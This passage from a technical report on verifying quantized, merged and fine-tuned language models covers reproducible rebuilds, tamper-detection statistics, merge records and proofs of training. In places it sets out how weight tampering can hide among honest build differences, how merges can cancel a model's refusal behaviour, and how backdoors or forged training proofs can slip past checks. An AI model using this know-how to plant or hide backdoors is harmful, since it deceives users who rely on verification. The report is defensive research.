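The last row deserves the most attention. In Liu and Tsai's smallest model, a wrong compiler setting changed 142 tensors and a slightly different importance matrix changed 141. If 334 tensors match exactly and the remaining one contains different weights, the environment is unlikely to be the cause. But mismatches in many tensors don't rule out tampering, because an attacker could spread small changes across them to imitate the effect of a different compiler.

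A rebuilder who can't explain a mismatch should report that the file was "not reproduced" and list the environments tried, without accusing anyone. They should report separately any rebuild that failed before the files could be compared. Reproducible Builds does this in its statistics for forky on x86-64, which list 1,279 packages that built but came out different and 376 that failed to build. For models, the second group would include files whose importance matrix is missing or whose parent model the developer has withdrawn.

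### How much tampering could pass as honest variation

A rebuilder who can't recreate the environment might still measure how far the published weights are from the rebuilt ones. Differences between honest builds are usually tiny, with a median of 0.014 standard deviations of a tensor's weights in the earlier comparison of two builds. Someone who changes a 4-bit code by one typically moves the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far.

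Liu and Tsai used this gap to build a test that counts the weights that have moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raises an alarm if there are too many. To find out how much tampering the test would miss, they changed randomly chosen codes in untampered rebuilds by one step, and increased the number of changes until the test could tell altered files from unaltered ones almost without error.

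The smallest amount of tampering a rebuilder can detect depends on what they know about the builds. If they know which two builds are involved, and the two differ only in contraction, the test can detect tampering once someone has changed about 0.02% of a tensor's weights. Other pairs of builds differ more. With an x86-64 build that used all of its processor's instructions, up to 0.19% of the weights moved past the limit without any tampering. A rebuilder who doesn't know the environment has to allow for such cases, so they can detect tampering only if it changes at least about 0.2% of the weights.

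In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these limits correspond to roughly 200,000 and two million altered weights. An attacker could change up to that many at random and the file would still look like an honest rebuild from another machine. The more environments a rebuilder has to allow for, the more weights an attacker could change without being detected.

About 0.13% of the weights in the 1.5B file that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce differ noticeably from their rebuild, which is within the range for honest builds. This is consistent with the file differing only because whoever quantized it used a different processor or compiler, but it doesn't rule out a smaller change hidden among the honest differences.

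Counting weights doesn't catch a few very large edits, so Liu and Tsai added a second test of the largest single change in the model. In untampered files, this change was at most 2.36 standard deviations. When they moved one code as far as it would go, the change exceeded this limit every time. They also multiplied all the scales in a model by a constant. A 2% increase ruined the model, and the first test detected it easily. Neither test detected a 0.5% increase, but it made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

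These limits apply to changes that an attacker places at random. When Liu and Tsai chose the places to avoid detection, they could hide changes to 0.43% of the weights, though these were the changes that altered the weights least. None of their statistics detected the targeted edit mentioned earlier.

For this reason Liu and Tsai don't recommend the tests as a defence. If every honest rebuild gives the same bytes, none of these limits matter, because changing a single code changes the hash.

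### Checking a random sample

A full rebuild means downloading the whole parent model and quantizing all of it. Recomputing a random sample of blocks and comparing only those with the published model would take less time. This could work for k-quants because llama.cpp chooses the scales and codes separately for each superblock of 256 weights.

Suppose a file has $N$ superblocks, an attacker has altered $m$ of them, and the rebuilder checks $k$ different ones at random. The first check misses the altered blocks with probability $(N-m)/N$. If it does, $N-1$ blocks remain, of which $N-m-1$ are unaltered, so the second check misses with probability $(N-m-1)/(N-1)$. The probability that all $k$ checks miss is the product of these fractions:

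$$P_{\text{miss}} = \frac{N-m}{N} \cdot \frac{N-m-1}{N-1} \cdots \frac{N-m-k+1}{N-k+1}$$

None of these fractions is larger than the first one, which equals $1-m/N$, so the product is at most $(1-m/N)^k$. Because $1-x$ is never larger than $e^{-x}$, this in turn is at most $e^{-km/N}$. The probability of detection is therefore at least $1-e^{-km/N}$. To make this 95%, the rebuilder needs $e^{-km/N} = 0.05$, which gives

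$$k = \frac{N}{m}\ln 20 \approx 3\,\frac{N}{m}$$

A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, $N/m$ is 270,000, and about 810,000 checks are enough. Using the exact product saves the rebuilder little, since it gives just under 800,000. The probability of detection is at most $km/N$, so even the most optimistic estimate requires about 260,000 checks.

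| Altered superblocks | Checks needed for 95% detection | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 8,100 | 0.03% |
| 100 | about 800,000 | 3% |
| 1 | about 25.7 million | 95% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who changes a large part of the model, but the rebuilder has to check almost everything to catch one who needs to change only a few blocks.

Proving that the sampled blocks belong to the published file requires additional data. The quantizer would have to publish a Merkle root, a single hash made by hashing all the blocks and then combining the hashes in pairs until one is left. To check one block against the root, a rebuilder needs about 25 other hashes, or 800 bytes. For 810,000 blocks this adds up to about 0.65 GB, although a combined proof could be a few times smaller.

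The rebuilder also has to confirm that each block was quantized from the right full-precision weights. An ordinary file hash verifies only a whole file, so the rebuilder would have to download the entire parent, about 14 GB for this model. The optional 1 GB shards in OMS wouldn't help, because a random sample of this size would include blocks from every shard. After downloading the parent, the rebuilder may as well quantize all of it, which usually takes minutes. Liu and Tsai also prefer a full rebuild wherever the output is reproducible.

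### Publishing rebuilders' results

A few rebuilders can do the full work once for everyone else. Liu and Tsai propose that these rebuilders sign their results and publish them in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but nobody can quietly delete from. A user can then look up the hash of a downloaded file to see who has reproduced it and who has tried and failed.

If all honest rebuilds give the same bytes, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file. A dishonest rebuilder can report a false mismatch, but others can repeat the work and contradict it. A false match is harder to notice because the expected hash is public, so a rebuilder can sign a match without quantizing anything, and the entry will look like all the others. Users therefore have to decide whose entries to accept, and it is safer to require several.

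A tool for Debian already works this way. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) describes how a user lists trusted rebuilders and sets how many of them must have reproduced a package before it can be installed. If a user requires two out of three, an attacker has to corrupt two rebuilders, and one offline rebuilder doesn't block installation. The tool reads the rebuilders' results as in-toto attestations, a format that lineage records can also use, so a version for models wouldn't need a new kind of statement.

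The rebuilders can see which packages a user is interested in, a drawback noted in the tool's documentation, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*. A company that doesn't want outsiders to know which models it is about to deploy could download a copy of the whole log instead of asking about individual files.

Even Debian's rebuilding infrastructure is unfinished. Levsen counts five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian and asks others to set up more, so that users don't have to put all their trust in him. He lists transparency logs as future work. For models, the attestations that ggufpacker publishes are a start, but they cover only files that quantizers packed with its own tool.

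Rebuilders should also work soon after a file appears, because rebuilding gets harder with time. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, tests whether it can reproduce an app when it publishes one. In a study summarised by Reproducible Builds, Nanni and colleagues later retried 18,904 app versions that had passed. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% passed a second time. Most of the failed builds were missing software that the app depended on. A GGUF file depends on less, but its parent model or importance matrix can disappear from a hub, and an old release of llama.cpp may not compile on a new system. A log entry from the week of publication would still be valid for that file even if this happened.

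## Merged models and adapters

A merged model has at least two parents, often from different publishers, while a quantized file has only one. The merged model's lineage record has to cover every parent, and anyone rebuilding the model has to obtain them all. A publisher can merge an adapter into the parent's weights or ship it as a separate file, a choice that quantization doesn't offer.

### How an adapter changes a model

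Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start training an adapter with $B$ at zero, so it has no effect at first. They set the scaling factor $s$ in the merge formula given earlier to $\alpha/r$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ (the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$) determines the adapter's size, and the constant $\alpha$ determines how strongly it acts. The scaling factor $\alpha/r$ is easy to miss. Hu and colleagues introduce it separately, so they write the merged matrix as $W + BA$, while *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) includes it in the merge equation.

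An adapter's $\alpha$ and $r$ are normally stored in a small configuration file next to its weights. Changing $\alpha$ from 32 to 320 in that file makes the update ten times as large without altering $A$ or $B$, so a signature on an adapter has to cover the configuration file too.

### Two signed files or one merged file

If the publisher ships the adapter separately, the user verifies one signature on the parent and another on the adapter, and the program combines them when it loads the model. The parent developer's signature remains usable, and the adapter's maker has to sign only a small file. Hu and colleagues made a 35 MB adapter for a version of GPT-3 that takes up 350 GB. A hundred such adapted versions take up about 354 GB if they share one copy of the parent, and 35 TB if each is a complete merged model. Verifying all hundred requires hashing the same amount of data.

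Speed is the main reason to merge. A separate adapter adds multiplications for every word the model produces. Merging removes them, so the merged model runs as fast as its parent. Some software also lacks support for separate adapters. IBM lists a vision model, granite-4.0-3b-vision, that requires a LoRA adapter, but LoRA support for retrieval tasks in IBM's GGUF pipeline is only planned, with no date. A merged file needs a new signature and a record that names both the parent model and the adapter.

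When a parent model and an adapter ship as two signed files, both signatures can be valid even though nobody has approved or tried the combination. An adapter fits any model whose matrices have the right dimensions, so one trained on the first version of a model will usually load without an error on the second version, or on a stranger's fine-tuned copy. The configuration file that Hugging Face's PEFT library saves with an adapter gives the parent's name but no hashes.

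Someone who has tested the combination can fill this gap with a third signed statement. It would list the hashes of the parent's weight files and of the adapter's weights and configuration file, and name the program that combines them. The number of statements needed grows quickly when users load several adapters at once. Ten adapters for the same parent make 45 possible pairs, and few publishers will test them all.

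### Precision and order of operations

Merging an adapter is only multiplication and addition, but the result still depends on how the computer rounds. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, its values are 1/128, or 0.0078125, apart. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and two adapters each add 0.003 to it:

| Procedure | Stored weight |
|---|---|
| Add the first update in bfloat16, then the second | 1.0 |
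| Add the two updates together first, then add the sum in bfloat16 | 1.0078125 |
| Add both in float32, then round to bfloat16 | 1.0078125 |

In the first procedure, the computer rounds 1.003 back to 1.0 because 1.0 is closer than the next value, 1.0078125. The same happens to the second update, so both updates are lost. In the other two procedures, the computer rounds 1.006 to 1.0078125, which is closer than 1.0. All three procedures follow the formula, so the record has to state the precision and the order of the operations.

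Hu and colleagues point out that one can recover the parent by subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights. This is fine for switching quickly between tasks, but because of rounding it may not restore the bytes that the developer signed. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1.0 gives 1.0, and subtracting it again gives 0.99609375, because the values just below 1 are closer together than those just above it. A user who wants to verify the parent has to download it again.

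Two computers can produce different merged weights even if they follow the same procedure. Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products, and the order of the additions can affect the result, as it does for an importance matrix. Computing in float32 and then rounding to bfloat16 removes most of these differences. One bfloat16 step spans 65,536 float32 steps, so two results that are one float32 step apart round to different values only about once in 65,536 cases. If a tenth of the weights in an eight-billion-parameter model differ by one float32 step, roughly 12,000 stored values will differ, which changes the hash.

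The effect on the model's output is usually small, but users do notice it. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, a user merged a float32 adapter into a bfloat16 parent and found that only about 10% of the final activations stayed identical, while some changed significantly. Someone replied that losing a bit of precision is inevitable. This is one user's report, without a controlled comparison.

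The order matters in another way when someone merges two adapters. The usual method, described in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), adds a weighted sum of the two products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ to the parent. Averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices first gives something else:

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

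The last two terms each combine half of one adapter with half of the other, although these halves were not trained together. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against merging the matrices separately because this can perform poorly. A record containing only the description "average of two adapters" could refer to either calculation.

### Merging several full models

People also merge complete models, most often fine-tuned versions of the same parent model. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods and mergekit, a program that carries them out.

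A weighted average multiplies each model's weights by a number and adds the results. NVIDIA describes a common form, the "model soup", which averages models from training runs with different settings. Task arithmetic works with differences instead. It subtracts the common parent's weights $\theta_0$ from each fine-tuned model's weights $\theta_i$, multiplies each difference by a chosen number $\lambda_i$, and adds everything back to the parent:

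$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

If the $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, the parent's weights cancel and this equals the weighted average, though the two calculations may round differently on a computer.

TIES is designed to stop the models' changes from cancelling each other. It discards the smallest changes in each model, adds up the remaining changes to each weight to find whether they point up or down overall, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.6. The positive changes add up to 0.7, which is more than 0.6, so TIES drops the third change and averages the other two, giving +0.35. Task arithmetic that multiplies each change by one third would give +0.03.

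DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. With a density of 0.3, it keeps each change with a probability of 30% and divides the ones it keeps by 0.3, so a change of 0.06 becomes either 0.2 or 0. If two runs use different seeds (the starting values for the random numbers), the probability that only one of them keeps a given change is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$, or 42%. Reproducing the merge therefore requires the seed.

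| Method | Random seed needed? | What else can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | No | Precision and order of additions |
| Task arithmetic | No | The same |
| TIES | No | Which of several equally large changes to discard |
| DARE | Yes | How the program turns the seed into random numbers |

The TIES entry is a practical problem in bfloat16, which has so few distinct values that many changes in a large matrix have exactly the same size. If the cut-off falls among them, two versions of the program could keep different changes. For DARE, the seed alone may not be enough to reproduce the merge, because PyTorch, the library mergekit uses for its arithmetic, doesn't guarantee the same random numbers on a CPU and a GPU or in different releases.

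### What a merge configuration records

A mergekit user specifies the merge in a configuration file before running it. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that the program then loads each source model, matches the tensors by name and applies the chosen rule. According to *mergekit*, Arcee AI's documentation for the program, the file can contain the method, the models, the common base, the weights and densities, the number type, and instructions for the tokenizer and chat template. This is much more detail than most quantizers publish, and Goddard and colleagues say the file makes merges easy to repeat and share.

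Some of the settings a rebuilder needs are outside the configuration file. In *phi-2-merge / mergekit /options.py* (Goddard, 2024), a copy of part of the program's source code, the random seed is a command-line option that is unset by default. Whether to compute on a GPU and the number of parameters per output file are also command-line options. The default is five billion parameters per file, so an eight-billion-parameter model fills two files. Choosing a smaller limit splits the same tensors into more files, all with different hashes. A later release may handle these options differently. Some published configurations include a line for the seed, but the documentation doesn't list it among the file's main elements, so a rebuilder should check whether the release in question reads it.

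*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes two complete DARE configurations for merging 70-billion-parameter models in bfloat16. Neither includes a seed, and each uses a density of 0.3 for one of its models, so a second run would probably differ in whether it keeps or drops 42% of that model's changes. One source model is listed only as "SFT-v1", so an outsider wouldn't know where to find it. The file *merge config*, apparently for another merge program, records a seed of 42 and the use of the CPU, but it identifies the models by folders on the author's computer.

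The meaning of a setting can also depend on the program's code, so the record needs the exact release. In the discussion *What is the density for TIES when using DARE*, a user asks whether the density in a combined DARE and TIES merge applies to one step or both, and gets an unchecked assumption and a link to the source code in reply. The PyPI page for Arcee AI's *mergekit* lists the SHA-256 hashes of release 0.1.4, which identify the program precisely. Arcee AI uploaded that release without Trusted Publishing, PyPI's method for tying an upload to an automated workflow, so the hashes don't show how it built the package.

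The tokenizer and chat template need attention because several models may supply them. By default, mergekit combines the vocabularies of all the input models when the configuration asks for a new tokenizer. If the user sets the chat template to "auto", the program picks the most common template among the inputs, so a template shared by two models can be chosen over a signed model's different template. The record should contain the hash of the merged model's template, since "auto" doesn't identify it.

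### A record with several parents

Suppose someone merges two fine-tuned models with DARE. Both come from the signed eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. A clinic trained and signed one of them, and an anonymous user published the other without a signature. Except for mergekit's own hash, the hashes are again invented:

| Entry | Place in the statement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | subject | Both weight files, 4ad1… and e83b…; config.json; tokenizer.json; chat template |
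| Procedure | buildType | Merge full models with mergekit |
| Configuration | resolvedDependencies | merge.yml, 6c0f… |
| Base | resolvedDependencies | example/model-8B; 91d4…, c65f…, 0e28…, 7fa3…; signature b83a… |
| First fine-tuned model | resolvedDependencies | clinic/medical-8B; weight files d7b2…, 18ee…; signature 52fa… |
| Second fine-tuned model | resolvedDependencies | user/chat-8B; weight files f390…, 6a4c…; signature: none |
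| Tool | resolvedDependencies | mergekit 0.1.4, 3fb375cf… |
| Options | externalParameters | Seed 42; CPU; five billion parameters per file |
| Arithmetic | externalParameters | Compute in float32, round once to bfloat16 |
| Environment | externalParameters | PyTorch version, processor type |
| Tensor hashes | byproducts | One per tensor |

The base model belongs in the list even if the publisher thinks of it only as a reference point. DARE subtracts the base's weights from those of the other two models, so a different base would give a different result. If the merge has several stages, the record also has to cover the intermediate models. Mergekit can use the output of one merge as an input to the next, and can merge adapters into its input models beforehand.

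Verifiers should report on each parent separately, because what they can check depends on whether it is signed and whether it still exists:

| Parent | Can a verifier check who published it? | Can a rebuilder use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and available | Yes | Yes |
| Unsigned but available | No | Yes, if its hashes match the record |
| Signed but deleted | Yes, from a saved copy of the signature file | Only from a copy with the recorded hashes |
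| Unsigned and deleted | No | Only from a copy with the recorded hashes |

In the example, a rebuilder can download user/chat-8B, confirm its hashes and reproduce the merge exactly without learning who made user/chat-8B or what they put into it. A user should trust the merged model no more than its least trusted parent. A low merge weight gives little protection, since the parent's maker could have made the changes larger to compensate.

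If the clinic deletes its model, a verifier can still confirm that the clinic signed files with hashes d7b2… and 18ee…, provided the person who made the merge saved the signature file. A mirror or another user can supply the files, and the verifier can check them against the hashes. If no copy survives, nobody can repeat the merge, but a rebuilder's signed report from before the deletion would still count as evidence.

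Calculating a missing parent from the merged model and the remaining parents usually doesn't verify the merge. For a simple average of two models, the missing parent is twice the merged model minus the other parent. This calculation gives an answer for any merged file, including one that somebody has tampered with. The answer is therefore evidence only if its hash matches the missing parent's recorded hash, and rounding usually prevents that.

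### Recomputing a merge

A rebuilder with a complete record can proceed as follows:

1. Download every parent, check the recorded hashes, and verify the signatures that exist.
2. Install the recorded releases of mergekit and PyTorch.
3. Run the recorded configuration with the recorded options on the same type of processor.
4. Compare the output tensor by tensor, then compare the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.

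The calculation works on modest hardware, because mergekit loads tensors only as needed and can run entirely on a CPU. Downloading the models takes more effort, since the three in the example total about 48 GB, three times as much as for checking a quantized copy of one of them.

The easiest merges to check involve no arithmetic. Mergekit's passthrough method, which was used to build the 120-billion-parameter model Goliath, copies whole layers from the source models and stacks them in a new order. If the number type stays the same, every tensor in the result is identical to a tensor in one of the sources, so a verifier can look for matches. The verifier also needs to check the order of the layers, since a rearranged model can behave very differently.

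A rebuilder can only partly check a DARE merge that has no recorded seed. If the program pruned one model's changes, each merged weight can have just two values, one with the change and one without it, so the rebuilder can reject a file in which any weight has a third value. But the publisher could have chosen freely between the two values for each of eight billion weights. A recorded seed fixes all these choices. A publisher could still try a million seeds and keep the one they like best, but that gives them only about as much control as choosing freely for 20 weights.

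There seems to be no systematic test of whether merges reproduce across machines, comparable to Liu and Tsai's work on quantization. Based on the arithmetic, simple averages should reproduce well if everyone uses the same precision and order of operations, but adapter merges on GPUs will probably reproduce less reliably.

### Merging into a quantized base

People often train an adapter on a model that is already quantized, because this needs less memory. Merging the adapter is then harder to record and check, since the same two inputs can lead to several outputs. The person merging can convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, add the update, and either keep the 16-bit result or quantize it again. They can also merge the adapter into the original full-precision parent, which differs slightly from the quantized model the adapter was trained on. The advice in the forum thread *Do I need to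 dequantization before merging the qlora* is to convert the weights back before merging, and the user's code does this in bfloat16.

Quantizing again after a merge can erase or enlarge the adapter's changes to individual weights. If neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.02 apart and a weight is stored as 0.10, an update of 0.004 gives 0.104, which rounds back to 0.10. An update of 0.012 gives 0.112, which rounds up to 0.12, so the weight changes by more than the adapter specified. PEFT warns users who merge directly into a 4-bit model that rounding may change the output.

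*QA-LoRA* (2023) avoids this by restricting the adapter. All the weights in a quantization group receive the same update, so merging changes only the group's offset and leaves every 4-bit code unchanged. A verifier could then check that the codes match those of the quantized parent, and examine only the offsets. The merge is exact only if the format stores the offsets precisely enough. Q4_K compresses them to 6 bits, so the merged offsets would need rounding again.

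For an ordinary adapter, a checker has to know which route the publisher took, which software converted the weights back, and which number type it used. The quantized base also needs its own lineage record because it is a derivative. It is simpler to merge the adapter into the signed full-precision parent, sign and record the merged model, and then quantize it separately. However, the publisher has to test the result because the adapter was trained on slightly different weights.

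### How merging can change behaviour

Even a perfectly recorded merge can behave unlike the models that went into it. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with Llama2-7B-Chat, a general one, using four methods. The table gives their scores on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU):

| Model | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 35.45 | 46.37 |
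| Meditron-7B | 24.07 | 33.06 |
| Linear average | 36.65 | 48.44 |
| SLERP (interpolation along a curve) | 36.91 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 32.27 | 45.03 |
| DARE with TIES | 27.56 | 41.17 |

Two of the merged models beat both parents on both tests, and the other two scored between the parents. All four have the same parents, but their medical scores span more than nine points. Goddard and colleagues write that every merged model outperforms Meditron on the medical benchmarks, but on questions from the US medical licensing exam the DARE merge scored 36.37 and Meditron 38.40. Each method had its own settings, so the results don't show which method is better in general, but they do show that the parents' scores alone were not enough to predict the merged models' scores.

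A merged model can perform poorly even when the models it was made from perform well. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* argues that training the individual models for too long harms the merged one. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* cites a finding that adapters merge poorly when their weights are highly aligned.

The same holds for safety. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever some internal score is above zero. The base model's score is 1.0, and each of two fine-tuned versions has lowered it to 0.4, so both still refuse. Task arithmetic that applies both changes in full subtracts 0.6 twice, giving −0.2, so the merged model complies. Averaging the two versions would have left the score at 0.4. In real networks the changes don't add up this neatly, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

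The drop in this example is accidental, but someone could design an adapter or a model to be harmless alone and harmful once merged. The Mind the Gap attack similarly hides behaviour that appears only after quantization. Testing and signing each part wouldn't reveal the harm, nor would having a rebuilder reproduce the merge exactly. Someone has to test the merged model itself, and a signed report of that test should include the merged model's hash.

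## Fine-tuned models

To repeat a quantization, a rebuilder needs a few gigabytes of public files, one program and usually a few minutes on a CPU. To repeat a fine-tune, they also need the training data, which may be a hospital's patient records or a company's emails, and much more computation. Full fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so training an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, would take roughly eleven hours to do this at 40% of its top speed, but the training also needs more memory than a single A100 has.

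A rebuilder with the data and the GPUs can still get different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training gave different results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. As with importance matrices, the processors add numbers in different orders and so round differently. In quantization, such a difference affects only the blocks where it occurs, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference soon spreads through the whole model.

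### What an exact replay needs

To get the same bytes, a rebuilder needs everything that affected the original run:

- the parent's files and, for a LoRA adapter, the random values that training started from
- the training records after cleaning and tokenization, in the order and batches that the run used
- the training program, its configuration and the version of every library
- the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), its settings, and its internal state if the replay starts partway through
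- the seeds for shuffling and for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the program divided the work among them
- the number types used for the calculations and for the saved files

Training libraries have settings that make the order of operations repeatable on one type of GPU, though they slow training. A rebuilder can often rent the same type from a cloud provider. For a small fine-tune whose data the trainer can share, using these settings on the same type of GPU is probably the cheapest way to repeat the run exactly.

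### A signed statement from the trainer

The least demanding evidence is a lineage record that the trainer writes and signs. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that the record cover the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), hardware, and run details such as start and end times. The trainer puts these claims in an in-toto statement with the finished model's hash and signs the statement through Sigstore.

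Tan and colleagues' list has no separate entry for the parent model, so the trainer of a derivative should add the hashes of the parent's weight files. The list also includes the hyperparameters and hardware details only as hashes. The trainer can later disclose these settings and prove that they match the signed record, but until then anyone rebuilding the model can't use them, because a hash doesn't reveal the original values.

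Listing a hash for every training record in the statement can leak information about private records, because anyone who can guess a record's exact contents can hash the guess and check whether the result is in the list. The trainer can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each record before hashing it.

Signing takes milliseconds and works for a model of any size. Tan and colleagues plan measurements in their position paper but don't report any. As with any lineage record, the user has to trust the signer, who could have trained on poisoned data and named a clean dataset instead.

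### Proof-of-learning and its critics

A trainer who saves checkpoints during the run lets others test the statement about how the model was trained. Jia and colleagues developed this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The proof contains the dataset, the weights at regular intervals, and a list of the data used in each interval. A verifier picks an interval, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the next saved weights.

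Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) divides the difference by the distance that the weights moved during the interval:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert R(W_{i-1}) - W_i \rVert}{\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are two successive checkpoints, and $R(W_{i-1})$ is the result of the replay. This test takes so much compute that a verifier can run it on only a few intervals. The verifier can use lighter checks on the rest, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's loss.

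A forger can exploit the tolerance by adding small errors that accumulate. Suppose a run has 100 intervals in which the weights move about equally far, and the verifier accepts an error of up to 1% of that distance in each interval. A forger can add a 1% error in the same direction every time. Each interval passes, but the final weights are off by about as much as an honest run moves them in one interval.

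The original argument for the method's security was that forging a proof for a stolen model takes as much work as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) undermined this by producing forged proofs that passed verification and took less work than honest ones. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found forgeries that took a fraction of the work of earlier ones and succeeded under different verification settings. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* claims that its combined tests catch every attack published by 2023. Srivastava and colleagues object that this approach assumes models temporarily overfit the data they are training on, which may not always be true.

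Proof-of-learning is meant to show that someone did the work of training. Even a perfect version would not rule out a backdoor in a derived model. An attacker can do all that work on poisoned records and provide a genuine proof, so someone still has to inspect the data.

Storage is also a problem for replay. A checkpoint for resuming full training of an eight-billion-parameter model typically holds about 96 GB of weights and optimizer state, so 100 checkpoints take up about 9.6 TB. For an adapter with 40 million parameters, 100 checkpoints take up only about 48 GB, so replay is much more practical for adapters.

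### Exact replay on different GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. Their trainer and auditor both calculate with 64-bit floats and round the intermediate results to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gives 1.499 and the auditor's gives 1.501, these round to 1 and 2. The trainer therefore records "down", and the auditor also rounds down, to 1. But if the results are 1.001 and 0.999, both already round to 1, and an auditor who copied "down" would get 0. So the trainer records a direction only when the result is far enough from the number it rounds to.

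With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three types of GPU. They tested ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The eight-billion-parameter model in the examples here is about 70 times larger than GPT-2. Proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as this method, because it would have to compare weights at every step to keep errors rare. Training a larger model with Srivastava's method would be slow, because 64-bit arithmetic is much slower than the 16-bit formats people normally use to fine-tune language models.

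Once honest runs match exactly, the trainer and auditor can settle a dispute by comparing hashes. Each hashes every checkpoint and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the two roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit. The auditor needs the training data and enough computing power for the full run.

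### Training in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. Intel's TDX, for example, protects a whole virtual machine. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, note that NVIDIA supports similar protection on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The hardware can also sign a report of what it is running, which is called hardware attestation. For a fine-tune it could work like this:

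1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The GPU proves with its own key that it is genuine and in protected mode, and sets up an encrypted connection with the processor.
3. The program hashes the parent's files, the training records and the configuration as it reads them.
4. The program trains the model and hashes the resulting weights.
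5. The program combines all these hashes into one and asks the processor for a report that contains it.
6. The hardware signs the combined hash and the measurement with a protected key, which the manufacturer has certified.
7. The user checks the certificate and the measurement, then compares the hashes with the parent's signed manifest and the derivative's files.

The hardware measures only the program, so the hashes from the third and fourth steps are only as reliable as the code that computes them. A malicious program could hash the signed parent and then train a different model, and the hardware would still sign the report. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that compiling it gives the expected measurement. Even a correct program will train on poisoned records if they are in the data, and the report will be valid even if the resulting model has a backdoor.

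The main advantages of training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) are that nobody has to repeat the run and the records stay private, but the user has to trust the hardware manufacturers. Srivastava and colleagues object that training inside a TEE is slower and that all guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. The slowdown varies because it comes partly from encrypting the data that moves between the processor and the GPU.

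Attested fine-tuning still lacks measurements like those for replay. Gan and Ghodsi describe protected GPUs as a complement to their system. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes hardware attestation as a feature that future Intel hardware will add.

The same steps could help with GPTQ and AWQ, the GPU quantization methods that may not give the same bytes twice. A quantizer would run the tool in a TEE, which would report the tool's measurement and the hashes of the signed parent, the sample text, the recipe and the quantized file. Users could then accept the file without reproducing it or taking the quantizer's word for which program ran. As with a rebuild, this wouldn't reveal a malicious parent or manipulated sample text.

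### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. The trainer first publishes commitments to the weights and data, which, like hashes, fix the values without revealing them. The trainer then expresses the training steps as equations between polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks a point from about $2^{254}$ possibilities, a false equation passes with a probability of at most about $1{,}000/2^{254}$, which is practically zero.

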